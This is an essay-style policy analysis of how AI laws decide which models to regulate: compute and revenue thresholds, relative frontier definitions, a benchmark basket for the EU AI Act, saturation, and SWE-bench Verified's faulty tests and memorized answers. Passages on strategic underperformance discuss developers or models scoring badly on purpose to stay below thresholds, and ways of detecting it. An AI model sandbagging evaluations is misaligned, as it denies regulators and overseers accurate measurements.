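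In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that a legal threshold based on computation gives developers another reason to use less of it. Banking law can use a bank's size as a trigger because banks generally want to grow, but computation is an expense that developers already want to reduce. Ball thought regulators would have two bad options. They could keep raising the threshold to follow the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reached the same abilities with less computation, or they could leave it unchanged and eventually regulate much of the industry.

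*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed the EU's figure of 10^25. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more and more models that are no longer among the best. It can also miss efficient models that match those the legislature had in mind.

Run-time computation creates another gap, because a developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each question or make several attempts, and neither counts as training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at run time can usually replace about 99% of the training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26 and remain far below the threshold. Counting run-time computation would close the gap, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes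 AI Governance* (2025) points out that coverage would then depend on how somebody uses a model as well as on the model itself.

A benchmark trigger has this problem too. The same model may score 50% with one quick attempt and 80% with an hour of reasoning, so a law that relied on the score would have to specify how much run-time computation the test allows.

### Definitions that move with the frontier

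SB 1047's benchmark clause compared every future model with the standard of 2024, while other definitions compare a model with its recent competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* quotes this definition and uses a similar one, in which a general-purpose model or system counts as frontier AI if it is "no more than a year behind" the best on a wide range of general benchmarks. Including systems matters because tools and software around a model can raise its performance.

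The second rule covers a model with score s at time t if

s ≥ B(t − 1 year)

where B is the best score that any model had reached by the date in parentheses. The number of models covered therefore depends on how fast the best score has risen. Suppose five models now score 100, 96, 91, 84 and 70 on some index of general ability.

| Progress over the past year | Best score a year ago | Models covered |
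|---|---|---|
| Slow | 98 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90 | 3 |
| Fast | 70 | 5 |

Each row has the same five models, so a fixed cutoff of 90 would always cover the same three. Under the relative rule, the model scoring 96 is not covered when progress has been slow, although it is just as dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a slowdown could leave very few systems covered. But the effect might not last, because slow progress at the top gives competitors time to catch up. If the scores a year later are 102, 101, 100, 97 and 90, the cutoff is 100 and the rule covers three models again.

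Models also stop being covered as they age. After a year in which the best score rises from 100 to 110, the cutoff is 100 and the model scoring 96 is no longer covered. This makes sense if the purpose is to examine models whose abilities are still unfamiliar. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that US chemicals law makes a similar distinction, requiring a license to manufacture any substance not on an official list of known ones. Dropping older models makes less sense if the purpose is to prevent a specific harm, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

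The one-year lag lets developers know the cutoff in advance. For a model due in six months, the cutoff is the best score from six months ago, although the company still has to predict its own model's score. Hooker proposed a different moving threshold, a percentile of the models released in a given year, preferably on an index that combines several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) likewise suggests covering the top percentiles on benchmarks that regulators update regularly. A percentile is harder to predict because it depends on what everyone else releases. Adding a hundred weak models would also lower the cutoff for a top-10% rule, which could then cover models it had previously left out.

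Under both kinds of relative rule, somebody still has to choose the benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers its definition mainly for research and policy discussions, and notes that regulations more often use computation, revenue or spending because these are easier to administer and predict.

### The trigger California adopted

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to advise the state on frontier models, and Wiener's SB 53 followed their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the benchmark clause and replaced the floor on training cost with a $500 million revenue test. The committee's earlier amendments had set the revenue figure at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups.

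A revenue threshold protects small companies without the main weakness of the cost floor, because a model doesn't fall outside the law when computation gets cheaper. SB 1047's final definition would not have covered Bargain, the imaginary model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million, but a startup that trained it would still have the basic reporting duties under SB 53. However, SB 53 would not cover Efficient, the model that reached the 2024 standard with 10^25 operations.

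### Narrow but dangerous models

Even SB 1047's original benchmark clause would not cover some models. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that only designs proteins can't write an essay or repair a program, so it would score close to zero on general benchmarks and be far from the frontier under a relative definition. A novelty test would not cover it either. Yet if it could help someone make a virus more contagious, it might be more dangerous than a chatbot that meets every one of these triggers.

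Executive Order 14110 addressed this with a separate threshold for biological models, which was a thousand times lower than the general one and would have covered the protein model. But the lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, and Cohere warned that developers could avoid it by keeping the share of such data low. For example, a developer could add enough ordinary text to bring the biological share down to 40%. The model would then face the general threshold of 10^26 even if it had learned just as much biology.

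*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using one trigger for general ability and others for particular dangers, any one of which would be enough. A biology trigger could test directly whether a model helps with dangerous laboratory work, and developers would find it harder to avoid by changing the mix of training data. It would need its own experts and secure test material, and would cover only the dangers regulators had thought to test for.

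## A basket of benchmarks for identifying the most capable models

A trigger for general ability needs somebody to choose the benchmarks and weight them, which the drafters of SB 1047's benchmark clause never did. Hobbhahn and colleagues did both in a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They propose a way to recognize high-impact capabilities, the standard for the AI Act's upper tier. A developer or regulator would run a model on a small set of well-known benchmarks, combine the results into one score, and compare it with the score of a reference model, an existing model that marks the threshold. This basket of benchmarks is a fixed task list, although the regulator would revise it every six months.

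### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks and use four of them in a worked example.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer exam questions from many subjects, with ten options each | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level science questions | Yes |
| MATH level 5 | Solve hard problems from mathematics competitions | Yes |
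| HumanEval | Write short programs | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 tasks) | Fix faults in real software | No |
| MLE-bench Lite | Build machine learning systems | No |

GPQA-Diamond is difficult even for people with a search engine. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that experts with doctorates get 65% right and skilled non-experts with web access only 34%. MATH level 5 consists of the 1,324 hardest test questions in a larger collection, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*.

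The study also has rules for choosing replacements. A benchmark should be generally accepted. More than 100 citations or regular use in developers' own comparisons might indicate this. It should measure general ability or add something the others don't test. Running it should take roughly no more than $1,000 in fees and three days of one skilled person's time, which is why the basket includes only a tenth of SWE-bench Verified. Its questions must be public so that developers can test their own models. Finally, it must not be saturated, which Hobbhahn and colleagues define as the three most capable models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. They admit that signs of acceptance such as citation counts are arbitrary and invite cherry-picking, so they would leave the final choice to whoever is responsible for the basket, perhaps with advice from a group of experts.

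### Turning four results into one score

The study combines the results with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for summarizing several related measurements in fewer numbers. Suppose a teacher gives a class a physics exam and a chemistry exam, then plots each student's physics mark against their chemistry mark. If students who do well in one subject usually do well in the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud. PCA finds the line along the length of the cloud. A student's position along that line is the first principal component, and here it is a fair measure of how good the student is at science. The side of the line the student falls on shows whether they are relatively better at physics or chemistry. PCA works the same way with four exams, except that the cloud has four dimensions.

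Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four benchmarks on 33 models. They rescaled the results so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate, and took the first principal component as their measure of general capability. This gave the formula

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where P, G, M and H are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, written as fractions between 0 and 1. Subtracting 5.25 puts the average of the 33 models at zero. The multipliers differ mostly because models' results lie closer together on some benchmarks than on others, so that each point there counts for more. After the rescaling, the four benchmarks carry almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each.

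For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with the unrounded multipliers. The table compares GPT-4o with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from January 2025 that reasons at length before answering, and with a perfect result.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
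| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Perfect result | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.90 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference model, which set the threshold at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it. They chose GPT-4o only as an illustration and thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference by July 2025. The highest possible score is 3.91 points above GPT-4o's. By January 2025, o3-mini was already 2.12 points above GPT-4o, or 54% of the way to the maximum.

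The study also offers a simpler version, which averages the four results with equal weights. In the worked example, this version would cover the same nine models, which all match or beat GPT-4o's average of 63.8%. An average is much easier to explain in a regulation, so the case for using PCA in the legal test is weak. PCA is more useful as a check that the benchmarks belong together.

### Stopping early

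Testing every model on all six benchmarks would waste money on models that are clearly not among the best, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro stays out of the upper tier and needs no more tests. The rest must reach 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5 before they take the remaining benchmarks and get a combined score. The percentages are illustrative, but they work well on the study's own data. Of the 33 models, 19 would have stopped after the first test, and all nine at or above the threshold would have reached the last stage.

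The stages make the trigger easier to avoid. With a combined score, good results on three benchmarks can make up for a bad one. If o3-mini had scored zero on MMLU-Pro, its combined score would still have been 1.05, just over the threshold. Under the staged procedure, a result of 64% on MMLU-Pro would have excluded it, even though its combined score would have been about 2.7. Requiring low results on two benchmarks before testing stops would cost little more, since GPQA-Diamond and MATH level 5 are cheap to run.

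### How stable the ranking is

The best evidence for the basket is that the ranking of models depends little on which benchmarks are in it. The first principal component accounts for 69% of the variance in the models' results, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The models therefore differ mostly along one general dimension, and those that are better at science questions also tend to be better at programming.

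Hobbhahn and colleagues then removed one benchmark at a time and compared each new ranking with the original. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, so only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. With just two benchmarks left, tau was still 0.80 to 0.88. When they added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to the results, tau was 0.97.

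These correlations cover models from the 2023 Llama 2 family to o3-mini. Most pairs of models in that range are so far apart in capability that almost any test would rank them correctly. A trigger depends on the few models near the threshold, where small changes matter more. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have overtaken GPT-4o with four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. If MMLU-Pro is removed and the other multipliers stay the same, Mistral Large and the cheaper GPT-4o mini both overtake GPT-4o, and the number of covered models rises from nine to eleven.

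Test settings can have just as large an effect. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI, a research group, measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and thought different settings explained the gap. Ten points on GPQA-Diamond are worth 0.33 in the combined score. The reference model's score varies too. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a testing company, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 53.8%, ten points more than in the study. With that result, the threshold would rise to about 1.3, and Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 1.11, would no longer be covered. A regulator would have to specify the exact version of the reference model and test it under the same conditions as the other models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend detailed instructions for this and suggest that the regulator supply ready-made software.

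### The DeepSeek-R1 result

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 with a score of −2.66. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It got 7.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing would get about 25%. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on, scored 1.83, well above the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their elicitation of R1 was broken. They present the table as a demonstration and warn that it may contain other such cases. QwQ-32B-Preview is probably one, since it got 81% on HumanEval and less than 3% on everything else. Llama 2 7B's score on MATH level 5 looks too high. The table gives this small model 73.3%, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers filled a few gaps in the data with estimates, which might explain that figure. Because all 33 models went into the PCA, the bad results also affected the multipliers.

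A real implementation would be more careful, as the study says it should be, but R1's result shows a danger specific to legal triggers. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has no reason to fix the settings that produced such a low score, whereas one that wants to advertise its model will notice the score and fix them. The study proposes that a regulator's result should replace the developer's if the regulator gets a much better one "with the same methods", but repeating the test with the same token limit would have produced the same −2.66. The study's test instructions cover prompt style, the randomness of the answers and the number of runs, but not the token limit. They would need to set one and exclude any run with too many unfinished answers.

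### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Models have since used up much of the remaining room on the four benchmarks in the formula.

| Benchmark | Best result in the study | A later high result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3% | 90% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.7% | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| MATH level 5 | 95.2% | 98% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| HumanEval | 97.0% | |

A model that got 90%, 95%, 98% and 97% on the four benchmarks would score 4.37, which is 0.53 below the maximum. That gap is smaller than the gain from GPT-4o to o3-mini, so the score could not reflect another gain that large.

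Testing companies have stopped using some of the study's six benchmarks. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026, as VentureBeat reported. In September it dropped GPQA-Diamond as part of version 4.2, describing the benchmark as "now saturated" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Vals AI no longer runs GPQA-Diamond on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both benchmarks as legacy tests, along with MATH-500, which is drawn from the same collection as MATH level 5. None of the study's six benchmarks is among the nine tests in version 5.0 of the index. SWE-bench Verified also has a contamination problem.

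Under the study's own rule, however, none of the four benchmarks is saturated on these figures. For GPQA-Diamond to qualify, each of the three most capable models would have to score at least 99%, which allows one wrong answer in 198. A few faulty questions could make that impossible. Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated this and would let the regulator lower the maximum for a benchmark whose answer key contains errors. But nobody knows the true maximum exactly, and a small difference can change the result. On September 1, 2026, the top three scores on Vals AI's leaderboard were 95.5%, 95.2% and 94.7%. The benchmark would be saturated if the regulator set the maximum at 95.5%, but not if it chose 96%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% suggests that both maximums are too low.

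A better rule would ask whether the benchmark still separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index of this kind:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the best model got 189 GPQA-Diamond questions right and the fifth-best got 186. That gives an S of 0.97, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as very high saturation. Their formula raises S by replacing the number of questions with its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't automatically look unsaturated. With all 198 questions counted, S is 0.64, or moderate. Still, a three-question difference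 is a weak basis for imposing extra duties on one developer and not another.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which all the leading models are stuck at a similar low score, because the index can't distinguish this from success. Akhtar and colleagues name HumanEval as a benchmark that saturated quickly. It has more citations than any other test in the basket (5,561 by July 2025), so selecting widely cited benchmarks, as the study does, tends to favor older ones that developers have had years to work on.

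### When saturation harms a trigger

A saturated benchmark can show whether a model passes a fixed threshold, but not which model is the most capable, because the best models all score near the maximum. If a law permanently set its threshold at GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond, a model scoring 44% would be near the threshold and one scoring 95% would be far above it, however closely the best models' scores were bunched. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task. That is harmless for a fixed threshold meant to catch models with a particular ability.

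The EU's standard, by contrast, refers to the most advanced models, so its threshold has to stay near the top of the scale, where saturated benchmarks are least informative. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on its index, but it was ninth on Vals AI's GPQA-Diamond leaderboard, with 93.4%. A GPQA-Diamond threshold at that level would also have covered three versions of Gemini Flash, Google's cheaper line of models. Being equally good at science questions would not make those models equally advanced. A harder test in the index, which asks questions about long professional documents, separated the leading models better, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 33.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Fable 5.1 26.2%.

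This is why Hobbhahn and colleagues want to review the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Each review would remove saturated benchmarks and raise the threshold so that it still separated the most advanced models from the rest. Some models would then drop out of the upper tier. Six months may sometimes be too long to wait. Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its index in January 2026, brought forward an interim update in September because models were improving so quickly, and then released versions 4.3 and 5.0.

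Changing the basket also changes what a score means. When version 4 replaced version 3, the best score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. A legal threshold of 60 would have covered the leading models before the change and none after it. A reference model prevents this, because the regulator can test it on the new basket and use its new score as the threshold. But the method fails if the new tests are so hard that the reference model and many weaker models all score close to zero. The regulator would then have to choose a newer reference model or keep some easier tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with the problem by putting old and new tests on one scale.

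### The cost of new questions

Somebody has to write the replacements, and Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this becomes harder as models improve. In their mathematical model, the usefulness of a question for telling the best models apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have become familiar with the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. A question that every model can answer doesn't separate them, and neither does one that none can answer. Suppose φ is 1 for a perfect match and 0.1 when models are two levels ahead. A new, secret question at the right level has a usefulness of 1. After models advance two levels it has 0.1, and if the question is also half-familiar, only 0.05. The validity of the whole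 benchmark is the weighted sum of these values, and as it falls, chance has more influence on the scores.

A benchmark for the best models therefore needs a constant supply of questions near their level. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals, supplied by micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over experts' main-job pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This fits the assumption, but pay at one point in time doesn't show how costs will change as models advance. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies will spend too little on good benchmarks, since they bear the full cost while regulators, customers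 and competitors share the benefit. They propose treating benchmarks as public infrastructure, publicly funded and run by an independent institution.

The argument is about comparing the best models, so it applies to a threshold that moves with them, as the EU's does. A fixed threshold needs questions near its own level. These questions don't have to get harder each year, and the regulator only has to replace the ones that have leaked.

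### Public or hidden questions

Developers can check for themselves whether the law covers their model if the benchmark questions are public, so Hobbhahn and colleagues would require any benchmark that developers run themselves to be fully downloadable. But public questions also end up in training data. The study mentions hidden test sets as a possible addition and leaves the choice to the regulator.

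Artificial Analysis, which has no duty to give developers legal certainty, has steadily increased its use of private tests. They made up 20% of its index before the September update, 40% after it, and 60% in version 5.0, based on the weights in its description of that version. Secrecy may not keep a benchmark useful for longer, though. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Their sample had only four private ones, so this is weak evidence. The result is still plausible, because hiding the answers prevents contamination but doesn't stop models from getting better.

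Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping current questions secret while publishing everything else about the test, including who runs it, how experts write and check the questions, and when the questions retire. This would help outsiders trust the results, but a developer still couldn't calculate its model's score in advance. A regulator could reduce that problem by publishing a practice set of similar difficulty and using the hidden set only for the final decision. It could also compare the two scores, since a model that does much better on the practice set has probably seen those questions during training, and one that does much worse on it may be underperforming on purpose.

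### Strategic underperformance

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several defenses against developers deliberately scoring badly to stay below the threshold. Developers would be barred from training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and statistical analysis or whistleblowers might expose those who did. Exact test instructions would leave less room for weak elicitation on question-and-answer benchmarks. They concede that weak elicitation would be harder to prevent on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where a model works with tools and the quality of the harness matters. For these benchmarks, they ask for a basic set of tools and argue that the best possible setup is unnecessary because the regulator only needs to compare models.

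The study also relies on reputation to discourage underperformance, since a low score makes a model look bad to customers. That was reasonable in early 2025, when developers advertised their results on most of these benchmarks, but it becomes less reasonable as a benchmark ages. Once testing companies stop reporting GPQA-Diamond, a poor result on it does little harm to a developer's reputation. Replacing old benchmarks promptly therefore helps against underperformance as well as saturation, provided that customers care about the new ones.

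Developers might also try to influence the choice of benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang show that a company gains from this whenever scores affect regulation or reputation, and can do it just by getting certain questions included or left out. In their model, companies want high scores, but a company near a legal threshold would want the basket to contain the tests on which its models do worst. This is a reason to keep developers off the committee that chooses the benchmarks.

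### What popular benchmarks leave out

Popular benchmarks contain few questions about the dangers that most concern regulators. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six widely used or recent benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. A language model sorted the questions after experts had labeled a sample of 597 to check its accuracy. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and a question could count toward both. Across all six benchmarks, only 31 questions tested offensive cyber abilities, and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve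 itself, or carry out AI research.

The figure for making things up is large partly because the sorting method often counted ordinary factual questions as tests of this tendency, on the grounds that a wrong answer would be a false statement. The zeros are more informative, but they don't apply directly to the basket, since Prandi and colleagues left out tests of programming and mathematics, and the only close overlap is MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

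The gaps would be most serious if a regulator used these benchmarks to decide whether a model was safe. Hobbhahn and colleagues use theirs only to find the most capable models, which must then undergo separate risk assessments. A general score can identify the models that need assessment without including questions about weapons, as long as dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability. MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, would narrow the gap on AI research, but the study's published formula doesn't include it.

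## How SWE-bench Verified stopped measuring coding ability

SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket, tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it soon became the industry's standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI also tracks progress in programming under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for safeguards. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the problems have faulty tests, and models have seen some of the answers.

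Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report or feature request that a programmer later resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then run on the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others check that the rest of the code still works. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

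The tests come from the programmer's own fix, so nobody wrote them with other solutions in mind. OpenAI knew in 2024 that this made some problems unfair. It had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound.

### Tests that fail correct answers

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were the cause, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem that an engineer flagged. They found that 59.4% of these problems had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

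| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One narrow test concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user wanted the tool to read type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of data a function expects. The programmer who added this feature wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. The description never mentions the name, so a model that writes a perfect solution but calls the function `read_hints` fails at the import, before its code is tested. A wide test comes from a mathematics library, where a single repair fixed three faults. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

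Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. The 82 flawed problems alone are 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI left 362 problems unaudited. Flaws that block correct answers would mostly be among the problems o3 had trouble with, which OpenAI did audit, but tests that accept wrong answers would more likely be among the unaudited ones.

### What the models remembered

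GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This information came from Django's public release notes.

OpenAI then looked for memorized answers in three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It used GPT-5 to question them. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original human fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to elicit details that the tested model could only have learned in training. GPT-5 could change its instructions and questions, or write the first words of the tested model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, specific information the tested model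 had revealed, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models reproduced some fixes or problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact code change when given only the problem's ID.

These examples prove exposure, but OpenAI did not publish how common it was. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed four other models each problem's description piece by piece and had human experts check the replies for details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the problems. The models recalled actual code from the fix, or details of the tests, on more than 18%.

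The lower figure is more informative because naming the right file or function counts toward the 65%, and a model that knows Django well might guess those. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier result that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it, so general familiarity may explain much of the recall.

### A legal threshold at 85%

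Suppose a law covered any model that scored at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified. If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could solve at most 418 of the 500 problems, or 83.6%. Every model the law covered would have solved at least seven flawed problems, so the threshold would mostly measure whether a model had seen the answers.

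Suppose one hypothetical model has never been exposed to the benchmark and solves all 418 sound problems. Another solves only 385 of them but has memorized the answers to 45 flawed ones, so it passes 430 in total and scores 86%. The law would cover only the second model, although the first is better at programming. The first model's developer may have avoided regulation just by filtering the benchmark out of the training data, which is good practice. Flawed tests also lower the score while exposure raises it, so the two errors partly cancel out and the total can look reasonable.

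The assumption behind the 83.6% is probably too strict, however. A good programmer might guess the name `get_annotation`, or notice the library's two other faults while repairing the first. Later scores are far above the supposed ceiling:

| Score | Where it comes from | Problems passed | Flawed problems among them, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.9% | Best result by February 2026 | about 405 | 0 |
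| 85% | The imagined legal threshold | 425 | 7 |
| 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 470 | about 52 |
| 97.0% | Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | 485 | 67 |

The last figure is from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which lists 17 runs above 85%. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Either most of the flawed problems were solvable after all, or exposure is very widespread, and a regulator can't tell which from the score alone.

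Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for memorized solutions on three versions of SWE-bench. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorized, then excluded the suspicious problems, which made up 8% to 15% of each version. Mythos Preview had led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the exclusions reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points on any version. This is decent evidence that most of the improvement was real, though it comes from the model's own developer. The check would also miss a model that remembered only the function name a narrow test requires and wrote the rest itself.

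Even without these problems, whether a model crossed a threshold would depend on the harness. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 in a simple harness with one tool and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. A threshold at 80% would cover the model only in the simple harness.

### Old problems in disguise

A more direct way to separate memory from ability is to give a model both an old problem and a new version of it. Chen and colleagues made new versions of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions throughout (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, and rewrote the parts near the fault without changing what they did. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the fault was still there and everything else still worked.

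The four models scored between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised problems. Renaming lowered scores the most. Because a disguise might also make code harder to read, Chen and colleagues applied it to problems from March 2026, which were newer than the models. Scores on those problems held up, although the models needed more steps. The drop on the older problems therefore seems to come from the disguise making them less familiar. The four were mostly small, cheap models, and the best models might lose less.

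Anthropic got a different result with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It found most of the questions and answers it searched for in its training data. But when it altered 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest, Mythos Preview and two competitors' models scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, so leaked questions don't always inflate a score. Anthropic could not make enough equivalent variants for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, so it left that score out of its report.

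These comparisons work only if the twin is as hard as the original and remembering the original doesn't help a model answer the twin. *CleanScore* (2026), which compares public questions with versions written for the audit, tested the second condition by leaking questions to models and measuring how much of the benefit carried over to paraphrases the models had never seen. A comparison with paraphrases won't detect the contamination that carries over.

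How much contamination affects a trigger depends on whether the threshold is a fixed score or a reference model's score. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 188 combinations of public models and benchmarks and found only three in which contamination had helped a model enough, relative to its competitors, to distort the ranking. If every model gains about eight points, a fixed threshold is about eight points too low, but a reference model's score still works as a threshold because it has risen too. That finding covers four older benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified may be different. The losses that Chen and colleagues measured there differed by 8.4 points between models, which is enough to change which models pass a reference model with a similar score.

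### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from more recent software. According to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, 731 of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks are public, and the others are held back or private. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorized the public tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of memorization than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

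The recommendation lasted about five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task had found 249. Other audits also found large problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reports that the grading produced 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed).

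Some of the broken tasks are too easy, so the ceiling calculation for SWE-bench Verified doesn't apply here. One task requires a cache, which stores data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it twice. The tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores anything would pass.

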